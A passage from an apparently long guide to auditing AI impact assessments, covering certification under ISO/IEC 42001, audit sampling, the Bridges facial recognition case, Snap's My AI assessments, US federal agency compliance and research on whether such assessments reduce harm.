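Suppose the chief executive signed version 3 of the assessment on 28 May, approving the software for group A only. The agency planned to start using the software on 1 June, and the auditor arrives in October.

The auditor should pick the file from the agency's inventory of AI systems, since an agency asked for a typical example will offer its best one. To check that the inventory is complete, the auditor could ask the payments department for every program with permission to hold a payment and compare that list with the inventory. A program missing from the inventory is probably a more important finding than anything in the fraud file.

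The assessment was approved on 28 May, but the payment system's log shows that the software first held a payment on 19 May, during what the team calls a technical trial. The agency therefore held real people's payments for nine days without an approved assessment.

To raise a finding that an assessment was done after launch, the auditor has to tie it to a specific requirement. Clauses 6.1.4 and 8.4 and control A.5.2 don't expressly require the assessment to come before launch, although control A.6.2.5 requires the organisation to ensure that "appropriate requirements are met prior to deployment". The strongest basis for the finding would be the agency's own procedure, if it bans live use before approval. A vague procedure makes the organisation harder to fault, so putting that ban in writing makes the audit more useful.

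The assessment covers version 4.2 of the software, and the server has been running version 4.3 since 12 August. That may be fine, but the auditor asks who decided that the update was too small to need a new assessment, and on what evidence. A dated test showing that the software flagged 40 of 1,000 old honest claims before the update and 41 after it would be good evidence, unlike a vendor email describing "minor improvements".

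The auditor then traces one promised safeguard, the release of held payments on day five. A staff test on 3 March shows that it worked once. The payment system records every hold, so the auditor can ask for all 1,472 holds from June to September instead of a sample. Of these, 31 (2.1%) lasted longer than five days. In the assessment, the agency committed to return to random checks if more than 1% of held payments missed the limit, but it didn't do so. The same list shows whether the software held any claims from group B, which the approval didn't cover.

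The auditor conducts interviews last, when they know what to ask. They can ask what was the worst harm the chief executive accepted, which objection was hardest to answer, who reports the number of late payments, and when the chief executive last saw that number. Someone who studied the assessment can answer without notes. The auditor should also ask an investigator what happens on day five, because the answer may reveal something the file doesn't contain, such as that staff can extend a hold by ticking a box.

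People can rehearse for interviews, and records can be misleading. The rules that NABCB reproduces require certification auditors to use interviews, observation and documents, which makes it harder for an organisation to pass an audit with paperwork alone.

#### Design and operation

A *test of design* checks whether a control would work if everyone followed it, while a *test of operation* checks whether people or the software carried it out throughout the period.

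| Control | Test of design | Test of operation |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before launch | Try to switch on a system without an approval number | Compare approval and first-use dates for every system launched this year |
| Release of payments on day five | Check that the rule covers every kind of hold, including ones that staff extend | List every hold that lasted longer than five days |
| Stop condition | Check that someone receives the figures and has authority to stop the software | Find a period when the figures passed the limit and see what that person did |

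The agency's stop condition was sensibly designed but failed in operation. The reverse also happens. If signatories at a second agency correctly completed the approval form for all sixty systems, but the form had no space for the reviewer's objections, the control would operate as designed and achieve very little. An auditor who only counted signatures would still rate the second agency above the first.

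Automatic controls usually need fewer tests of operation than human ones, because code should treat identical cases the same way until somebody changes it. A human reviewer can become less careful when tired, so the auditor has to look at many cases from different weeks.

#### Major and minor nonconformities

Certification auditors grade what they find. ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2015), better known as ISO/IEC 17021-1, sets general rules for bodies that certify management systems. It defines a nonconformity as major if it affects the management system's capability to achieve its intended results, and as minor if it doesn't. Several minor ones about the same requirement can add up to a major one. For the benefits agency, the grades might be:

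| Finding | Likely grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One file omits the software version, but the release log identifies it | Minor | An isolated gap that the auditor can resolve from another record |
| The agency reviewed one low-impact system three weeks late | Minor | The review took place and nothing had changed |
| Five of ten systems went live before approval | Major | The approval process doesn't control launches |
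| Late payments passed the stop limit and nobody acted | Major | A safeguard and the check on it both failed |
| The auditor thinks that wrongly flagging 4% of honest claimants is too many | None | ISO/IEC 42001 sets no maximum error rate |

The definition concerns the management system and doesn't mention the people affected. A single missed form could lead to a family losing its home and still be classed as minor, if everything else suggested that the process worked. An auditor might reasonably reply that avoiding such harm is one of the system's intended results. Either way, if the evidence suggests an immediate and significant risk, the audit team leader must report it to the client and, if possible, to the certifier.

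The grade of a nonconformity decides what has to happen before a certificate is issued. The certifier must verify that the organisation has corrected a major nonconformity, but it can accept a plan for correcting a minor one. A questioner on the website of European Accreditation, the association of Europe's accreditation bodies, described a company that had added missing topics to its template for management reviews but wouldn't use the new method until the following year. The company still received its quality management certificate, and the questioner complained that the certifier had certified a client that demonstrably didn't meet every requirement. Similarly, the benefits agency could be certified with a new approval form that nobody had yet filled in, provided the auditor had graded the problem as minor.

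### What a sample can miss

Auditors rarely have time to read every assessment. Suppose the agency has 60, of which 6 are defective, and the auditor reads 10 chosen at random. The chance of missing all six is:

P(no defective files in the sample) = C(N − D, n) ÷ C(N, n)

Here N is the number of files, D the number of defective ones and n the sample size, while C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With these figures:

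C(54, 10) ÷ C(60, 10) = (54/60) × (53/59) × … × (45/51) ≈ 0.317

So the auditor would see ten good files about 32% of the time, even though one file in ten is defective. Larger samples help a lot:

| Files read, out of 60 | Chance of missing all 6 defective ones |
|---|---|
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 32% |
| 20 | 8% |
| 30 | 1% |

An auditor who read ten different files each year would reach the last row in the third year. By then, a defective assessment might have done most of its damage.

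An auditor who finds no defects in a random sample of 10 files can report that result, but can't conclude that the other 50 are sound. If 14 of the 60 files were defective, such a sample would still be clean about 5% of the time. ISO/IEC 17021-1 acknowledges that audits rely on samples and so don't guarantee full conformity.

Choosing files by risk can find defects more reliably than choosing at random. Say 12 of the 60 systems can stop a payment and all six defective files are among them. A random sample of 5 from those 12 has less than a 1% chance of missing every defect. But if the defects were in systems that the agency had wrongly rated as harmless, an auditor who sampled only those 12 would miss all of them. A sensible plan is to take most of the sample from the systems that could do the most harm and a few files at random from the rest.

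The formula also assumes that the auditor recognises every defect in the files they read, which is optimistic when the defect is a bad estimate rather than a missing date. It doesn't cover systems missing from the inventory, because the auditor can't sample them.

### How certification works

An organisation that wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate hires a certification body, and a national accreditation body such as NABCB checks that the certifier is competent.

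The first audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors study the design of the management system, including its documents and risk assessment, and decide whether the organisation is ready for stage 2. In stage 2, they check whether the organisation does what the documents describe. For the benefits agency, stage 1 would cover the assessment procedure and stage 2 would include work like the October audit. Somebody who took no part in the audit then decides whether to grant the certificate. If the certifier can't verify within six months of the end of stage 2 that a major nonconformity has been corrected, it has to repeat stage 2 before recommending a certificate.

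Surveillance audits follow in the first and second years, and a recertification audit in the third. The first surveillance audit is due within twelve months of the certification decision. Surveillance audits needn't cover the whole system, but they must include complaints, changes, earlier nonconformities and operational control. Some certifiers have apparently tried to do less. European Accreditation (2022) published a question about procedures that limited the first surveillance audit to documents and records, although ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires every surveillance audit to include operational control. An auditor who read only the fraud file in the second year would miss the 31 late payments.

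Outsiders can prompt a check too. A certifier must handle complaints about the organisations it has certified and consider whether their management systems are effective, and it may audit them at short notice. A welfare adviser with fifteen similar cases could therefore write to the certifier as well as the agency, though few advisers will know that a certifier exists.

#### What ISO/IEC 42006 demands of auditors

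ISO's *Information technology* (2025), published as ISO/IEC 42006 in July 2025, adds rules for certifying AI management systems. Each auditor needs:

- education or training equivalent to university level
- four or more years of full-time practical work in IT or data protection, and a year or more of work related to AI
- at least 24 hours of training that included audits of AI management systems
- at least ten audit days, or three full management system audits, in the past five years.

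The team as a whole must also know about impact assessment, data quality and bias, and be able to trace signs of serious harm to people back to the responsible part of the management system. For the September eviction, that could mean working back from the claimant to the late payment, the release rule and the official who should have acted on the stop condition.

One year of AI-related work is a modest requirement. An auditor with that experience should notice that the agency never tested the software on people with irregular pay, but might not find a mistake in the test. Experience of ISO/IEC 42001 audits is also scarce. Team leaders are supposed to have learned from someone who has carried out at least three, but audits of information security systems can count instead for up to two years after the year of publication, which on a plain reading means until the end of 2027.

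The rules on independence are stricter. A certifier can't advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on AI management, data protection or risk management, or carry out their internal audits under another name. Before the audit, the certifier must ask which information the client won't show, such as source code or raw data. If it can't audit the system adequately without that information, the audit can't go ahead until the client arranges access. This is another reason for the benefits agency to secure access to its vendor's test results in the contract.

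The client pays the certifier, which ISO/IEC 17021-1 recognises as a potential threat to impartiality. Accreditation and the separation of auditors from decision-makers reduce the problem, but a certifier that fails too many clients may lose business to a more lenient competitor.

#### What a certificate leaves open

A certificate applies to the management system, within a stated scope, and is based on the samples the auditors examined. The auditors check some matters of substance, including whether the organisation has identified the controls its risks require. They don't certify that the fraud software is safe or that the assessment is right, so the agency could still pass if it followed its procedure and honestly estimated 49 lost homes a year when the true number was 150.

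The certificate must state that it doesn't authorise the labelling of products, processes or services, so a vendor that advertises its fraud model as "ISO 42001 certified" is misusing it. The rules also describe a certification audit as "not a legal compliance audit", although the auditors consider whether the management system can help the organisation meet its legal duties.

A buyer should ask for the certificate's scope and for the statement of applicability, whose version number appears on the certificate. If the vendor has excluded the controls on impact assessment, the buyer should ask why. The certifier must confirm on request whether the certificate is still valid and what it covers, except in unusual cases such as a security concern. These checks cover only the vendor's management system, not the agency's decision to hold payments.

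### Which authorities can inspect the record

Government authorities can ask whether an organisation obeyed the law, which a certifier doesn't decide. Their access to the record varies.

In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) can check how agencies follow M-25-21 through periodic reviews, the annual inventory and requests, but it doesn't automatically receive the assessments. An agency's inspector general, who investigates the agency from within but reports independently, has a statutory right to its records and could repeat every step of the October audit.

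The deployer will send the completed FRIA template to a European market surveillance authority. The authority can also demand further documents and inspect premises under the EU's general market surveillance rules, which the AI Act extends to deployers. Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can obtain documentation created under the Act when they need it for their work. An authority can't tell from the template alone whether the agency released payments on day five, so it would also need to ask for the payment records.

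California's privacy agency receives a summary with the executive's declaration, but either the agency or the state's attorney general can require the full risk assessment report at any time. The business then has 30 days to supply it. That may be long enough to write a report from scratch, so the regulators should also ask for the version history.

Thirty days is generous for an organisation that keeps its records properly. The benefits agency could test itself by picking a system at random and asking someone outside the project to produce the approved assessment, the reviewer's objections, the version now running and proof that one safeguard worked last month. If that takes more than a day or two, the signatory probably couldn't find them in an emergency either.

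## How assessments fail in practice, and what the evidence shows

British authorities have closely examined two organisations' data protection impact assessments (DPIAs) for AI and published their findings. The mistakes they found could also occur in an AI impact assessment.

### The police DPIA in the Bridges case

Between May 2017 and April 2019, South Wales Police tested live facial recognition at about 50 public events. Cameras captured the face of everyone who passed, and software compared each one with a watchlist, usually of 400 to 800 people. If the software found a likely match, an officer compared the two pictures before colleagues approached the person. The police may have scanned around 500,000 faces, and the system deleted almost all of the data immediately.

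Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, said the cameras had caught him twice, once near a police van on a shopping street and once at a defence exhibition. He lost his case in the High Court in 2019, but in 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled for him on three of his five grounds, including the one about the DPIA (*R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police*).

In their impact assessment, the police explained how the system worked, acknowledged that people might find it intrusive, and wrote that they meant to process "as many individuals as possible". They also recognised that the right to private life was relevant, and concluded that they would respect it if they used the system as described.

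The court disagreed with that conclusion. The police could interfere with private life only under rules that properly limited their discretion, and the existing rules left officers too free to decide whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. One watchlist category was "persons where intelligence is required", which could cover almost anyone. For locations, the DPIA only described where the police had already used the cameras, such as music events and indoor arenas. Because the police had assumed that their use of the system was lawful, they hadn't assessed the risks these gaps created or planned measures to address them.

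The DPIA failed only because of one wrong premise, and more detail elsewhere would not have fixed it. The Information Commissioner, who joined the case, also argued that the police had neglected racial and gender bias in the DPIA, but the court treated that as outside the ground of appeal.

The court dealt with bias under a separate law, which requires public authorities to consider equality when they make decisions. The police had written an equality impact assessment in April 2017, headed "Initial Assessment", and never wrote another. They had also never checked whether the software made more mistakes with women or people from ethnic minorities. In response to the case, a constable reviewed 290 alerts and reported that he had seen no bias.

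| | Alerts | Correct | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 188 | 64 | 124 | 66% |
| Women | 102 | 18 | 84 | 82% |

The higher figure for women was partly due to two people on the watchlists whose faces were so generic that they matched many passers-by. The constable classed about 98% of both the correct and the wrong alerts as white north European. That leaves about five alerts for everybody else, which is far too few to show whether accuracy differed by ethnicity.

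The court's more basic objection was that the constable knew who had triggered an alert but not who had walked past without triggering one. To look for bias, the police needed the share of innocent people in each group whom the software flagged, like the 4% and 9% in the worked example. They couldn't calculate it without a separate test, because the system had deleted the faces it didn't flag to protect people's privacy.

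The supplier wouldn't release details of its training data, but said the data contained roughly equal numbers of men and women and a wide range of ethnicities. The court accepted that this secrecy might be commercially understandable, but held that it didn't excuse a public authority from meeting its own duty. The judges also rejected two other common defences. They held that having an officer check each match was not enough, partly because people make mistakes too, and that running the system as a trial made it, if anything, more important to find out about bias.

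The police did win on proportionality. The court considered the effect on Bridges negligible, and held that a very slight impact doesn't become weightier because many other people experience it too. The ruling is a useful caution against treating many trivial effects as a serious one, but it wouldn't help an agency that delays thousands of people's income, because each delay matters on its own.

The court declared that the police had acted unlawfully, the only remedy the parties thought necessary. In March 2022 the force announced new trial deployments to test for bias, as Jacques (2022) reported in *South Wales Police to resume trial deployments of live facial recognition technology*. The force resumed regular use of the technology in April 2023, after a study by the National Physical Laboratory, according to ITV News' *South Wales Police to bring back facial recognition cameras* (2023).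 The phrase "no risk of bias" in that story's headline is too strong. The laboratory found no significant difference between groups at the match threshold the police intended to use, but more false matches for Black people at lower thresholds. An assessment that relies on the study should therefore state the threshold and treat any reduction in it as a significant change.

The police got a proper answer about bias almost six years after they first used the facial recognition technology. They now write longer assessments. South Wales Police and Gwent Police's *Joint Data Protection Impact Assessment* (DPIA) for another facial recognition tool is 90 pages long. In the list of reasons for doing a DPIA, the forces marked biometrics, innovative technology and "invisible processing", but left "risk of harm" blank.

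### Snap's five versions

Snap, the company behind the messaging app Snapchat, began considering an AI chatbot in January 2023 and launched one the next month. The chatbot, "My AI", uses OpenAI's language models. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), obtained every version of Snap's data protection impact assessment (DPIA) for the chatbot and described them in its *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024).

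| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February 2023 | First DPIA |
| 27 February | Launch to paying subscribers |
| 13 April | Second DPIA |
| 19 April | Launch to all UK users |
| 19 May | Third DPIA; the ICO formally demands all versions |
| 26 May | Fourth DPIA, which Snap gives to the ICO the same day |
| 6 October | Preliminary enforcement notice |
| 22 November | Fifth DPIA |
| 21 May 2024 | Final decision |

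Snap completed its first DPIA apparently on time, three days before its chatbot launched, but the assessment lacked detail. It rated each risk in single words, such as "probable" and "significant", without giving reasons. It said internal policies virtually eliminated the risk of anyone tracking users' conversations, but didn't describe them. It also left out how many people used the chatbot.

The most serious problems concerned children. Between 1 March and 18 April, about 35% of My AI's average daily users in the UK were aged 13 to 17. Snap wrote that the risks would be "compounded" for this group, yet the two versions of the assessment it completed before the launches contained no extra measures for them. In all four early versions, Snap rated the remaining risk to teenagers as "high" and marked it "accepted". A company that gives this rating must consult the regulator before starting,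 which Snap had not done.

Snap replied that "high" was a mistake. A senior executive said in a signed witness statement that Snap had settled on "medium" in meetings just before the launch, that someone had recorded this wrongly, and that nobody noticed the error as it passed from one version to the next. The ICO remarked that Snap had called its process "careful, thorough and rigorous", but accepted the explanation and found no breach of the duty to consult.

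This outcome was generous because it gave one executive's later account more weight than four documents from the time. The account may well be true, but that would mean nobody who could correct the entry read it carefully in three months, even though it was the most important line in the file for a child using the app.

Snap initially relied on a notice warning users not to share confidential or sensitive information with the chatbot as a safeguard. While the investigation was under way, it moved the warning from the notice to a support page. Snap did not explain why in the DPIA, although it had evidence that users were sharing sensitive information.

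The fifth version was much better. Snap described step by step how data moved between itself, OpenAI and its advertising partner Microsoft. It explained its rating of each of seven general risks, listed the alternative safeguards it had rejected and why, and went through all 15 standards of the ICO's code on children's data. It also set out specific measures for teenagers. In December 2023 Snap put a revised notice into the app, and it later let parents turn the chatbot off on a teenager's account.

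The ICO decided that this version met the legal requirements, so it had no grounds for an enforcement notice. It made no final finding that the earlier versions had broken the law. It also declined to endorse Snap's reasoning, including the claim that users would probably be more tentative with My AI than with other services. In *We warn organisations must not ignore data protection risks* (2024), the ICO told companies to deal with such risks before bringing products to market. Snap kept the chatbot running throughout, produced a compliant assessment nearly nine months after launch, and paid no fine.

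### How far US agencies have complied

Both of these cases came to light because somebody complained or investigated. The US federal inventories give a broader picture, although agencies fill them in themselves. The 2025 inventory lists 3,611 uses of AI (ExecutiveGov, *OMB’s latest inventory shows rapid growth in federal AI use*, 2026). Agencies called 445 of them (about 12%) high-impact, and 215 of those belonged to the Department of Veterans Affairs (Government Executive, 2026). Many of the 445 were not yet in operation.

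After the 3 April 2026 deadline, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done about the required practices and compared their answers with their updated inventories (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*).

| Agency | Position shortly after the deadline |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Completed the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses; moved four others back to development or retired them |
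| Labor | One high-impact use, which it reported as compliant |
| NASA | One high-impact use, with monitoring unfinished and no completed independent review |
| State | Two high-impact uses, with no information on an appeal process for either; retired a third |
| Environmental Protection Agency | One deployed high-impact use that didn't yet meet every requirement; relabelled another as not high-impact |
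| Energy | Relabelled both of its deployed high-impact uses as not high-impact |
| Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security | No updated inventory |

Completed inventory fields are weak evidence that an agency follows the practices, but the gaps are informative. NASA told FedScoop that its high-impact AI use had the proper guardrails, but its inventory listed two of them as unfinished. FedScoop (2026) later reported that Homeland Security posted its update in July, more than three months late.

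Immigration agents use Mobile Fortify, a Homeland Security app, to photograph people and identify them by their faces. DHS AI Explorer, a third-party copy of the department's inventory, lists the app as operational since 20 May 2025, with testing and the impact assessment both in progress. In January 2026, FedScoop found that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) was using the app while still working on the assessment, and had yet to identify the app's potential impacts. The April deadline hadn't passed, so ICE could argue that it still had time, but people had already been facing those impacts for eight months. The app had an authorisation to operate, but that doesn't show that anyone had accepted the risk of misidentifying somebody.

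#### Waivers and changed labels

Agencies have hardly used waivers. FedScoop found one at the Department of Energy, where the chief AI officer had waived the independent review of a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, even though the department classed the tool as not high-impact, which would mean it didn't need a waiver. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) covers four agencies' compliance plans. Labor and a small justice agency expected to issue no waivers, while Homeland Security and the General Services Administration did not disclose whether they had any.

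The low number could mean that agencies are complying, or that changing a label is easier than asking for a waiver. In the 2025 inventory, agencies marked another 110 systems as presumed high-impact but not actually high-impact, about one for every four systems labelled high-impact, according to AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026). Some of these decisions are surely right. Energy, for example, relabelled general office assistants, and few people would lose a benefit because of them. An outsider would need the written reasons to judge the rest.

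Agencies also did this under the previous rules. Homeland Security first classed 33% of its AI uses in 2024 as affecting safety or rights, then downgraded several immigration tools and ended at 20%, according to New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory*.

#### What outside auditors found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found a more basic failure at the Small Business Administration. The agency published its first AI inventory in March 2026, although the requirements dated from 2020. Its officials couldn't determine why it had published none before, citing missing documentation and staff turnover (GAO, 2026). The agency had used a machine-learning tool against fraud in pandemic loans from 2021, and had an internal list of 21 AI uses in 2024, as FedScoop reported. Without a public inventory, people outside the agency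 who didn't know about a tool couldn't request an assessment of it.

Homeland Security's inspector general said the department relied on vendors' assessments of their own products and did little to validate them, according to Biometric Update's *DHS struggles to implement AI strategy amid federal policy shifts*. South Wales Police made much the same mistake.

Langevin cites a 2023 study that found similar problems. Researchers could verify fewer than 40% of the actions that federal AI rules required, and nearly half of agencies had failed to publish an inventory. Later figures look better, though the rules and measures differ.

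#### Canada

In 2024 Joanna Redden, a researcher at Western University in Ontario, published a register of about 300 automated tools that Canadian federal bodies had used or tested. At the time, the government's website listed fewer than 20 algorithmic impact assessments. The gap doesn't prove that departments broke the rules, because many of the tools were outside the directive that requires these assessments. They either predated it or played no part in decisions about people. But a member of the public couldn't tell which tools were missing a required assessment.

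### Research on the quality of assessments

In *A systematic review of artificial intelligence impact assessments* (2023), Stahl and colleagues narrowed 181 documents to 38 that set out a way to assess AI's impacts. They compared the purpose, scope, timing, methods and transparency of these 38, which overlapped a fair amount but had no common content or structure. They concluded that such assessments are best understood as a way to make people reflect on and discuss the consequences of AI.

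Most of the 38 items in the review were frameworks and templates, so it mainly covers what organisations are told to do. It provides little evidence on how well they fill in the forms or whether anyone changes a system afterwards.

Bogucka and colleagues (2025), in *Impact Assessment Card*, designed a short card summarizing an impact assessment report with 12 focus group participants, then tested it online with 235 developers, compliance experts and members of the public. Each online participant received either the card or a full report and wrote an email supporting or opposing a proposed AI system. In all three groups, those with the card finished faster and wrote better emails.

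This supports putting a good summary at the front of an assessment. But writing an email about an imaginary decision is much easier than signing for a real one. A signatory also needs the details that a card leaves out, such as the reviewer's objection about group B, so the card shouldn't replace the file.

In *RiskRAG*, Rao and colleagues (2025) examined about 450,000 model cards, the short descriptions that developers publish with AI models. Only 14% mentioned risks, and 96% of those copied the text from a small set of other cards. The researchers then built a tool that uses a language model to draft risk reports from existing cards and about 600 real incidents. In a first test, 50 developers preferred its reports to ordinary model cards. In a second, with 115 developers, designers and media professionals, the reports led participants to choose between models more carefully.

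A model card is much shorter than an impact assessment, and the people who built the tool also tested it. Still, ordinary model cards set a low standard, and a language model can probably suggest harms that a tired author would miss. But somebody has to tell the model that the benefits agency's automatic release fails on public holidays, or what eleven claimants said at a workshop. A fluent draft also makes it easier to skip gathering such facts. A team could sensibly write its own list of harms first, then have the model propose more, with a person supplying the evidence for each entry.

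There seems to be no good study of whether requiring organisations to do AI impact assessments reduces harm to people. Researchers would need to compare similar systems with and without an assessment and follow the people affected. This is difficult when many agencies can't list their systems.

### Whether paperwork stands in for change

The main criticism of impact assessments is that organisations write them about themselves. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (Metcalf et al., 2021) argues that people construct "impacts" in order to evaluate a system, and that these may differ a good deal from the harm someone suffers. What counts as an impact therefore depends on who helps define it. For example, the benefits agency could define its impact as "average days to a decision", measure it accurately and report an improvement, but leave out the families who missed their rent.

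In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, Selbst (2021) explains why a law can't easily fix this. The developer alone has much of the information a regulator needs, so the regulator has to leave it some discretion and rely on its cooperation. Companies will use that discretion as they do elsewhere, to avoid liability and protect profits. Their lawyers will prefer vague descriptions of harm, because a precise one could be used in court. An organisation can end up with all the forms and committees of a careful one without having changed any of its products.

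The cases fit this criticism fairly well. Snap wrote four versions before it gave reasons for its ratings, and agencies moved systems out of the high-impact category close to a deadline. Selbst still sees value in assessments, though he expects them to do poorly at first at preventing harm and better at producing documents that regulators can learn from. He thinks they could also help change the industry's culture over time. The Snap file shows why the documents are useful, because without the early versions nobody could have seen what the company had left out.

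Supporters of assessments usually propose four remedies, and the evidence for them is uneven.

Publishing makes gaps visible. FedScoop could find NASA's unfinished review and the relabelled systems only because agencies have to post their inventories. But the assessments themselves mostly stay private. FedScoop reported that the Department of Labor keeps its impact assessment form in a "secure repository". A duty to publish also achieves little if organisations decide for themselves whether it applies. New York City requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to post a yearly bias audit. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students checked 391 employers and found 18 audits. The researchers couldn't tell whether the other 373 were breaking the law or weren't covered by it.

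**Outside review** has the best evidence. Snap's assessment improved greatly after the ICO's preliminary notice, and South Wales Police obtained an independent bias test after losing in court. In both cases the change followed pressure from a body that could demand documents and impose consequences. Both reviews came after launch, too late to help the people already affected. An independent office inside the organisation may help earlier. *Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies* (Bamberger and Mulligan, 2008) compares how two US departments handled privacy when they adopted radio identification chips. Homeland Security did better than the State Department under the same legal duty, which the paper attributes partly to Homeland Security having a privacy officer with real status and independence. Two departments are a small sample, but the finding supports letting reviewers raise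 concerns without going through the project team.

**Consultation.** People who live with a system often know about harms that its developers don't, which in principle is a strong reason to consult them. But there is little evidence that consultation changes decisions. Organisations also use the word loosely. South Wales Police wrote in their DPIA that they had taken every opportunity to demonstrate facial recognition to the public, but a demonstration doesn't give anyone a chance to object. Consultation works only if someone has to respond to what participants said.

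**Power to halt.** An assessment is more likely to matter if a bad one can stop the project. Kun notes that people who expect a forum to judge them badly may adjust their plans in advance, so a sanction can work without anyone imposing it. That argument is theoretical, but the April deadline is a partial test. Veterans Affairs took four high-impact uses out of operation, and Labor told FedScoop that it had paused or discontinued any use that fell short. Neither case proves that the assessment was the cause, because an agency might have dropped a tool for cost or poor performance. The threat of a halt also gives agencies a reason to relabel systems, as Energy did, so the power to halt needs an independent check on which systems are exempt.

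### Warning signs

A reader can often spot a weak assessment without technical knowledge. Each sign below can have an innocent explanation, so it's a reason to ask questions before drawing a conclusion.

| Warning sign | What may have happened | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Approval dated after launch | The assessment played no part in the decision | This is a renewal, and an earlier approval exists |
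| No project refused, delayed or altered | Nobody uses assessments to decide anything | There have been few projects, or teams drop bad ideas early |
| Identical text for different systems | The author copied an old file | The systems share a component |
| Reviewer's comments without answers | The team ignored them, or the signatory never saw them | The answers are in another record |
| High risk marked "accepted" with no reason | Nobody considered whether it was acceptable | The reasons are in a separate decision |
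| A safeguard that no longer exists | Nobody updated the file after a change | The organisation replaced it with a better one |
| A "high-impact" label removed near a deadline | The agency wanted to avoid the requirements | A review found a real mistake |

A record without refusals is more suspicious when an organisation has assessed many projects. Suppose one project in ten deserves to be refused or substantially changed. A set of five projects would include no such case about 59% of the time (0.9⁵), so a clean record means little. With 40 projects, the chance falls to about 1.5% (0.9⁴⁰). A reader should then ask for one example of a system that staff changed because of an assessment, and what it was like before. The organisation may have a good example that isn't in the record, because teams can change a system informally before they write anything down.

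A reader can easily find copied text by searching several files for a distinctive sentence. The most revealing copies contain something that can't be true of the second system, such as a reference to claimants in an assessment of a recruitment tool. Comparing versions of the same file is also useful. In the Snap case, the "high" rating for teenagers stayed the same through four versions and two launches, and a reader who compared them could have asked why the company had accepted that risk.

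Unanswered comments are probably the most useful sign, because they show where somebody saw a problem. If the reviewer of the fraud software wrote "Why does the system flag group B more often?" and the next version contains no answer or change, the reader knows what to ask and whom. A file with no comments is harder to interpret. The reader can ask the reviewer what would have made them object, and a reviewer who did the work should be able to answer at once.
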